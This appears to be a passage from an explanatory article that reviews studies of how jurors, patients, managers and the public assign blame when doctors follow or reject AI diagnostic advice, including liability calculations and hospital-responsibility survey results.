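Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong are serious enough to discourage radiologists from disagreeing. Patients then undergo follow-up scans and tests they do not need. A radiologist who investigates every warning avoids the risk of rejecting a correct one, but with the hypothetical AI described above, two-thirds of the patients investigated would have no bleed.

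A doctor who cares only about avoiding lawsuits should still not follow every recommendation. Harm has to happen before anyone can sue over it, so the risk of liability is

*P*(harm) × *P*(liable, given harm)

The experiments measure only the chance that jurors will find against a doctor once harm has occurred, not the chance of harm itself. Suppose jurors would find against a doctor 50 per cent of the time after harm from following the AI, and 75 per cent of the time after harm from rejecting it. If following the advice carries a 9 per cent risk of harm for a particular patient and rejecting it carries 4 per cent, the doctor's risks of liability are 4.5 and 3 per cent, so rejecting it is safer for both doctor and patient. At these verdict rates, rejecting the advice is legally safer whenever it reduces the risk of harm by more than a third. Tobia and colleagues make the same distinction,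 and add that if a doctor is confident enough that the AI's advice will do harm, that should outweigh any legal advantage in accepting it.

### Punished for departing or protected for following

If jurors judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting advice than for following it, they may be adding blame for the departure or reducing it for compliance. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with a doctor who received no advice. Bernstein and colleagues made that comparison and found that most of the effect was extra blame. Compared with when the radiologist had no AI, blame rose by nearly 20 percentage points when the radiologist contradicted the AI and fell by about 6 when both missed the bleed.

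Experiments on older diagnostic aids had different results, though they are not evidence about current AI. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 154 undergraduates and 166 medical students read about a doctor whose patient did badly. Participants found less fault with a doctor who had agreed with a computer aid, or followed it against his own opinion, than with one who had no aid. A doctor who defied the aid got about as much blame as one without it, so he lost only the protection that complying would have given him. The medical students judged less harshly than the undergraduates but accurately predicted the undergraduates' judgments, so future doctors seem to have a fair idea of how the public will see them.

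The most realistic of the early experiments used a filmed trial. In *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent each of 1,000 American adults eligible for jury service a DVD of one of eight versions, and 655 returned usable answers. The case involved a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions, the doctor used the Alvarado score, where a score of 4 suggests appendicitis is unlikely and 7 suggests it is probable, and either followed the result or went against it.

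The full article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), reports that using the aid did not affect whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. That judgment depended on whether he operated when there were many symptoms and held back when there were few. The earlier conference abstract had reported that defying a high score made an adverse verdict more likely. In the full article, jurors who found against the doctor wanted to punish him more if he had defied the aid than if he had followed it. This would matter to a lawyer deciding how much to offer in a settlement, even if the chance of losing stayed the same.

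The reliability of the aid may explain some of the disagreement. Lowe and colleagues (2002) asked real jurors to consider a hypothetical lawsuit against an auditor. When the decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it, and less responsible for relying on it when it was wrong, than if there had been no aid. When the aid was unreliable, neither choice made much difference. This is encouraging, because the jurors judged roughly as they should. The result also agrees with the radiology results on error rates. People who hear nothing about reliability may assume that an AI system is very reliable, and that assumption would hurt a doctor more today than it would have in 2006.

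### Does the reason matter?

The chemotherapy and radiology experiments varied what the AI advised and what the doctor did, but not the doctor's reason for disagreeing, so they cannot show whether a good justification would have reduced the blame.

Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, did vary the reason, though for not consulting an aid rather than for departing from its advice. The physician had the aid available but did not use it, and the patient did badly. Participants learned that the aid was more accurate than the physician. They gave lower ratings to physicians who did not trust the aid and higher ratings to those who believed they already knew what it would show.

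The stated reason changed people's opinion of the doctor, but they do not seem to have favored the better reason. If an aid is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor's certainty about what it would say is a poor reason not to consult it. That certainty may have sounded like competence, and distrust of the aid like prejudice. Physicians who consulted the aid and then ignored it also got low ratings. Those who did not consult it, for either reason, were rated no lower than physicians who had no aid. This suggests that not consulting an aid is safer for a doctor's reputation than consulting it and disagreeing, though it could well be worse for the patient.

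A useful experiment would give jurors different versions of Dr Parker's case. In one she would give no reason for rejecting the anticoagulant, in another she would cite "clinical judgement", and in a third she would cite the patient's earlier bleed and explain that the AI might not have considered it. In a fourth she would say that the patient looked better than the scan suggested, which is honest but hard to check. Half of the jurors given each version would read that the patient recovered. If citing the earlier bleed reduced blame only when the patient recovered, a sound reason would be of little use to a doctor in court.

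### When the outcome is good

Judgments of a doctor matter even after a good outcome, because patients decide whether to return and managers decide on bonuses. In Pezzo and Pezzo's other experiment, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor whose diagnosis was right or wrong. When the doctor had used a decision aid, a wrong diagnosis looked less bad to them and a right one looked less good, as if they gave the aid some of the blame or credit.

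Patients may think less of a doctor for using a computer aid even before they know the outcome. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) studied this in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, with students who imagined having a possible ankle fracture or a blood clot in the leg. A later survey of 1,276 adults, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found that mentioning AI lowered ratings of a doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to book an appointment. The competence rating was 3.85 with no mention of AI and 3.66 when the doctor used it for diagnosis.

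People can therefore respect a doctor slightly less for consulting AI and then blame the doctor more for not following its recommendation. These attitudes can be consistent, since a patient choosing a doctor may want someone who can work without a computer, while a juror looking back at an injury may want to know why the doctor disregarded a warning.

The HR Director's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment in which managers decided bonuses for people who had either followed an AI recommendation or used their own judgement. Managers penalised those who departed from the recommendation, even when the result was better. They also reportedly wanted people to follow the AI even when its advice was less likely to succeed. That is harder to defend than ignoring a good outcome, which can be correct because a reckless decision sometimes pays off. A manager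 may find it easier to check whether an employee followed a recommendation than whether the employee had good reason not to.

### Clients of auditors, mechanics and bankers

People may expect different things of different occupations. In one experiment by Pezzo and colleagues, people judged a physician and a car mechanic who had a computer diagnostic aid and did not consult it. When the diagnosis turned out badly, not consulting the aid made no significant difference to the physician's competence ratings but raised the mechanic's. People also judged the mechanic more negligent than the physician overall. The reason for the mechanic's higher competence ratings is unclear, and one experiment is too little evidence to support an explanation.

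*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a study of customers at a large European savings bank. Some received investment advice from AI alone, and others from AI and a human banker, who had the final say. The researchers had considered that bankers might override good AI advice, but found that they did not. However, they measured how far customers followed the advice, not whom they blamed for losing money, so we cannot assume that a client would forgive a banker for a costly departure.

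### Blaming the hospital

A patient may complain about the hospital instead of the doctor. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked 299 people, mostly in Britain, how they would react if medical care had injured a patient. They rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.80 when AI alone was involved, 5.10 when a doctor and AI worked together, and 4.67 when a doctor acted alone. Their willingness to complain or take legal action fell in the same order.

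A second experiment, with 602 people, compared ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, describes three of them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the doctor reviews or builds on what the AI has produced. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input.

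| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor only supervise or review the AI did not significantly reduce the blame. People held hospitals less responsible and made fewer complaints only when the doctor had made an independent assessment, and the fall in threatened legal action was not statistically significant. This resembles the radiology result. People are more forgiving if a doctor has thought about the case independently, and they do not assume this happened just because a doctor approved the AI's answer.

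The hospital and chemotherapy experiments measured blame for different parties, so the hospital results may be compatible with the chemotherapy finding that following the AI reduced blame. If a doctor follows bad advice from a system that the hospital bought, people may blame the doctor less because they blame the hospital more. Choi and colleagues did not vary whether the doctor agreed with the AI, so their results don't show who would be blamed for a departure.

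### What patients want to hear beforehand

Patients generally want doctors to use their own judgment rather than obey AI. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, patients and clinicians stressed that clinicians must be free to reject recommendations, but respondents also worried that clinicians would do so without a good reason. Norwegian patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* expected doctors to take an AI's assessment seriously, combine it with their own expertise, and be able to justify how they used it. They wanted a human to answer for mistakes, partly because a machine is harder to blame.

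More patients now arrive with advice from AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that this advice seldom conflicted with the doctor's, and that when it did, patients rarely sided with the AI. Most asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer based on what the doctor had said, or saw another doctor. So a doctor who disagrees with an AI system starts with a good deal of trust and can explain the disagreement while the patient can still object. These findings don't show how the same patients would feel after an injury. But a patient who helped to choose monitoring over an anticoagulant would at least already know about the AI's advice if an injury led to a lawsuit.

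### From a survey to a jury

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read or watched a made-up case and answered on their own. Written cases leave out the opposing experts who would tell a real jury whether the AI should have been believed. The chemotherapy results come from a single story about one drug. Many participants also failed the attention checks, and Tacconelli and colleagues analysed only about half of the American adults who took part. A rating of 4.74 for reasonableness also doesn't show what verdict a jury would reach.

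Deliberation could make the effects larger or smaller. If 75 per cent of the public would side with the patient, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has a 95 per cent chance of starting with at least seven members who agree, compared with 47 per cent if 53 per cent of the public would. If juries usually end up siding with their initial majority, reading a scan twice would matter much more to the verdict than the experiment suggests. But one juror who points out that the AI gives many false alarms might persuade the rest. Most claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do.

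The chemotherapy and radiology experiments also included harm in every version. This makes sense for a study of lawsuits, but it means the experiments cannot measure outcome bias in how people judge departures from AI advice. They show that when a patient is harmed, people blame a doctor who rejected the AI's advice more than one who followed it. To find out how much of the blame is due to the harm itself, researchers would need to show other people the same decision with a patient who recovered.

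Hospitals and courts could apply the same idea to real cases. An expert reviewing Dr Parker's decision could receive her note and the scan as they stood that night, mixed in with the records of similar patients, most of whom did well. The expert would then say which decisions were acceptable before learning any patient's outcome. For a missed bleed, the expert could read the scan among a hundred others, with the AI's false alarms left in. The mixing matters because an expert who receives only one file from a lawyer can guess the outcome.
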